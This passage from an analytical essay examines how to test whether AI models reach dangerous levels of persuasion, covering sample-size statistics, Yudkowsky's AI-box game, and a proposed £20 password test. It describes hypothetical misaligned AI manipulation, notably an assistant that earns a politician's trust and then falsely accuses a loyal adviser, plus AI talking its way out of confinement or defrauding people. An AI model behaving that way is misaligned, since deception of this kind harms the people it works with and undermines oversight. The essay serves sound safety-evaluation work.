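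The test would also miss most of the models it was meant to catch. A model that could persuade exactly 95 per cent of people would persuade all 59 participants only 4.8 per cent of the time, and even one that could persuade 99 per cent would fall short almost half the time. A developer therefore couldn't treat one or two refusals as proof of safety. It would need at least seven refusals among the 59 to be 95 per cent confident that the true share was below 95 per cent.

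Current models would easily get that many refusals in a short conversation, judging by the opponents who did not switch sides in the debate experiments. A developer could therefore show fairly easily that a model is below the critical level under particular conditions, but would learn little about safety. A model that could talk one person in five into giving up their savings would also be below that level, and it would be extremely dangerous.

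A random sample is hard to get because researchers can't force anyone to talk with a model. If 30 per cent of those invited decline and the model persuades everyone else, the result shows only that it can persuade at least about 70 per cent of people. Those who decline may be the most resistant to persuasion, and refusing to engage is an effective way to resist.

Ethics is the biggest obstacle, since no review board would allow a seriously harmful action. Even if researchers secretly blocked the final step, such as a bank transfer, participants would learn afterwards that they had been willing to ruin themselves. Researchers could use a harmless action instead, but then all 59 participants might comply because they had no reason to refuse.

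### Whether a model could ever become that persuasive

Much of the early debate about this question drew on a game that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began playing in 2002. He played an AI confined to a computer, and a volunteer played its gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours, and the gatekeeper could win simply by refusing to let the AI out. Yudkowsky won the first two games, then won one and lost two against people who had staked money on the result. He never published the conversations.

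The games suggest that people can be wrong about what they will refuse to do. They are very weak evidence about AI, because the gatekeepers knew they were talking to Yudkowsky and that nothing dangerous would escape. Three wins in five games are also compatible with a true success rate from about 15 to 95 per cent.

Sceptics about superhuman persuasion often argue that the best human persuaders may already be close to the limit of what is possible, because people have always had to persuade one another and resist being cheated. Humans had no such reason to evolve a talent for advanced mathematics, so AI has more room to surpass them there. This argument is plausible, but people evolved to deal with other people, not with a partner that can make 37 factual claims in 15 minutes. In the experiments with debaters, how strongly people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how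 many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

Another argument is that developers lack a good way to train models to persuade. A program can cheaply check millions of mathematics answers. For persuasion, developers need human reactions, and any one person may change their answer for unrelated reasons. This makes training slower, but not necessarily too expensive. Chen and colleagues estimated a cost of $2.39 per conversation for recruits on Prolific, so a million conversations would cost about $2.4 million. The UK's AI Security Institute seems to take the possibility of such training seriously. It does not allow researchers to share most transcripts from the experiments with debaters, partly because someone could use transcripts labelled with their results to train persuasive models.

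Such data would mostly teach a model to change opinions in a survey. That skill may not carry over to getting people to take harmful actions, since it hardly predicted success at getting petition signatures in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. Criminals have a better signal, because they can see which victims pay.

People might also resist simply because they know they are dealing with an AI, but the evidence for this is weak. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), policy messages moved people's views by 9.7 percentage points on average, and telling readers that an AI had written the messages made no significant difference overall. Older people reacted somewhat worse to the AI label than to a human one. However, these were ordinary political messages, and people might be more careful if an AI asked them to do something harmful.

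Those who think superhuman persuasion is possible point out that different people fall for different persuaders. One person might follow a preacher and another a salesman, and a single model could imitate both. Suppose ten persuaders can each win over 20 per cent of people. If their successes are independent, 89 per cent of people would give in to at least one of them, but if the same people give in to all ten, the total is still 20 per cent. The model would also have to pick the right approach for each person, or try several without making them suspicious. In the experiments described earlier, personalisation usually added little, which suggests that current models are not good at this.

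AI can also practise far more than any person. A chatbot that held 100 million conversations a day would match a canvasser's 10,000 in about nine seconds. However, the model would improve only if its developer recorded which conversations worked and trained it on them.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) compares superhuman persuasion to an intelligent adult convincing a child to act against the child's interests. But adults also have authority over children and control much of what they know, and even with these advantages they often fail to persuade them. The paper also describes an AI winning over a dictator by offering technological or political advantages, which is closer to a bargain than to persuasion and requires only one person's agreement.

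A more convincing route is trust the AI has earned. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* argues this with the example of a politician whose AI assistant has given excellent advice for months. The assistant then falsely claims that a longtime human adviser is disloyal and supplies selected evidence. Other people who rely on the same AI repeat the claim. The politician has no particular reason to question it more than the AI's many earlier surprising claims that turned out to be true.

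The quiz experiment offers some indirect support for this argument. As the quiz went on, people followed Claude less often when it argued for wrong answers, but there was no clear decline when it argued for right ones. An AI that lied only once in a thousand answers would give people few chances to learn to distrust it. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the biased assistant had a larger effect on people who had trusted it beforehand (0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The politician example also assumes that AI outperforms people at all remote work and that no rival AI exposes the lie.

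AI is currently more persuasive than experts mainly because it supplies more information, but supplying even more may not help much because people can read only so much. A model that wrote 3,000 words per reply instead of 300 would probably lose most of its audience. A model that can change the minds of about half the people who disagree with it on a policy would need some other advantage, most plausibly trust, to persuade almost anyone to do something harmful.

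### A lower threshold

When OpenAI published its scale, Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that its critical thresholds seemed too high, since a mistake at that level could be disastrous. Another reason to set a lower threshold for persuasion is that a company can't ethically confirm that a model has reached the critical level, and much of the harm could happen before a model gets there.

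Researchers can test whether AI is "better than the best experts" at persuasion, but AI has already met that standard in typed conversation. A developer that adopted it would have to add safeguards now because its model moved opinions by 14 points, compared with 10 for a champion debater. Neither figure measures how many people the model could defraud. A useful threshold would therefore need to specify how often the model must succeed in persuading people to make a real sacrifice, as well as how it must compare with human persuaders.

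Researchers could give each participant an account containing £20 that they may keep, and ask them beforehand whether they would give a stranger the account's password. A developer might count a model as crossing the threshold if, after up to a week of messages, it gets the password from at least one in ten of those who said no, and does so at least twice as often as experienced human persuaders. The researchers could refund any losses afterwards. If none of 29 such participants gave up the password, the developer could be 95 per cent confident that the true share was below 10 per cent. To show that it was below 1 per cent, which would matter more for mass fraud, the developer would need 299 participants, all of whom refused.

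The choice of action would matter more than the exact percentage. The week-long romance scam experiment's results would meet both numerical conditions, but the volunteers had little reason to refuse a harmless app. The £20 test would be stricter, though people may still guard £20 less carefully than their savings.

A lower threshold would also produce more false alarms. A developer might restrict a model that is good at getting strangers' passwords in a test but no more useful to real criminals than the tools they already have. False alarms may be acceptable if the safeguards are easy to apply, such as closer monitoring, but stopping development on the same evidence would be harder to justify.

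Even this test would miss the case of the politician and the trusted assistant. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* suggests that an AI would only need to get people to do something "slightly crazy", such as dismissing a loyal adviser. The danger in this case comes from the trust built by months of good advice, which a week of messages from a stranger can't reproduce.
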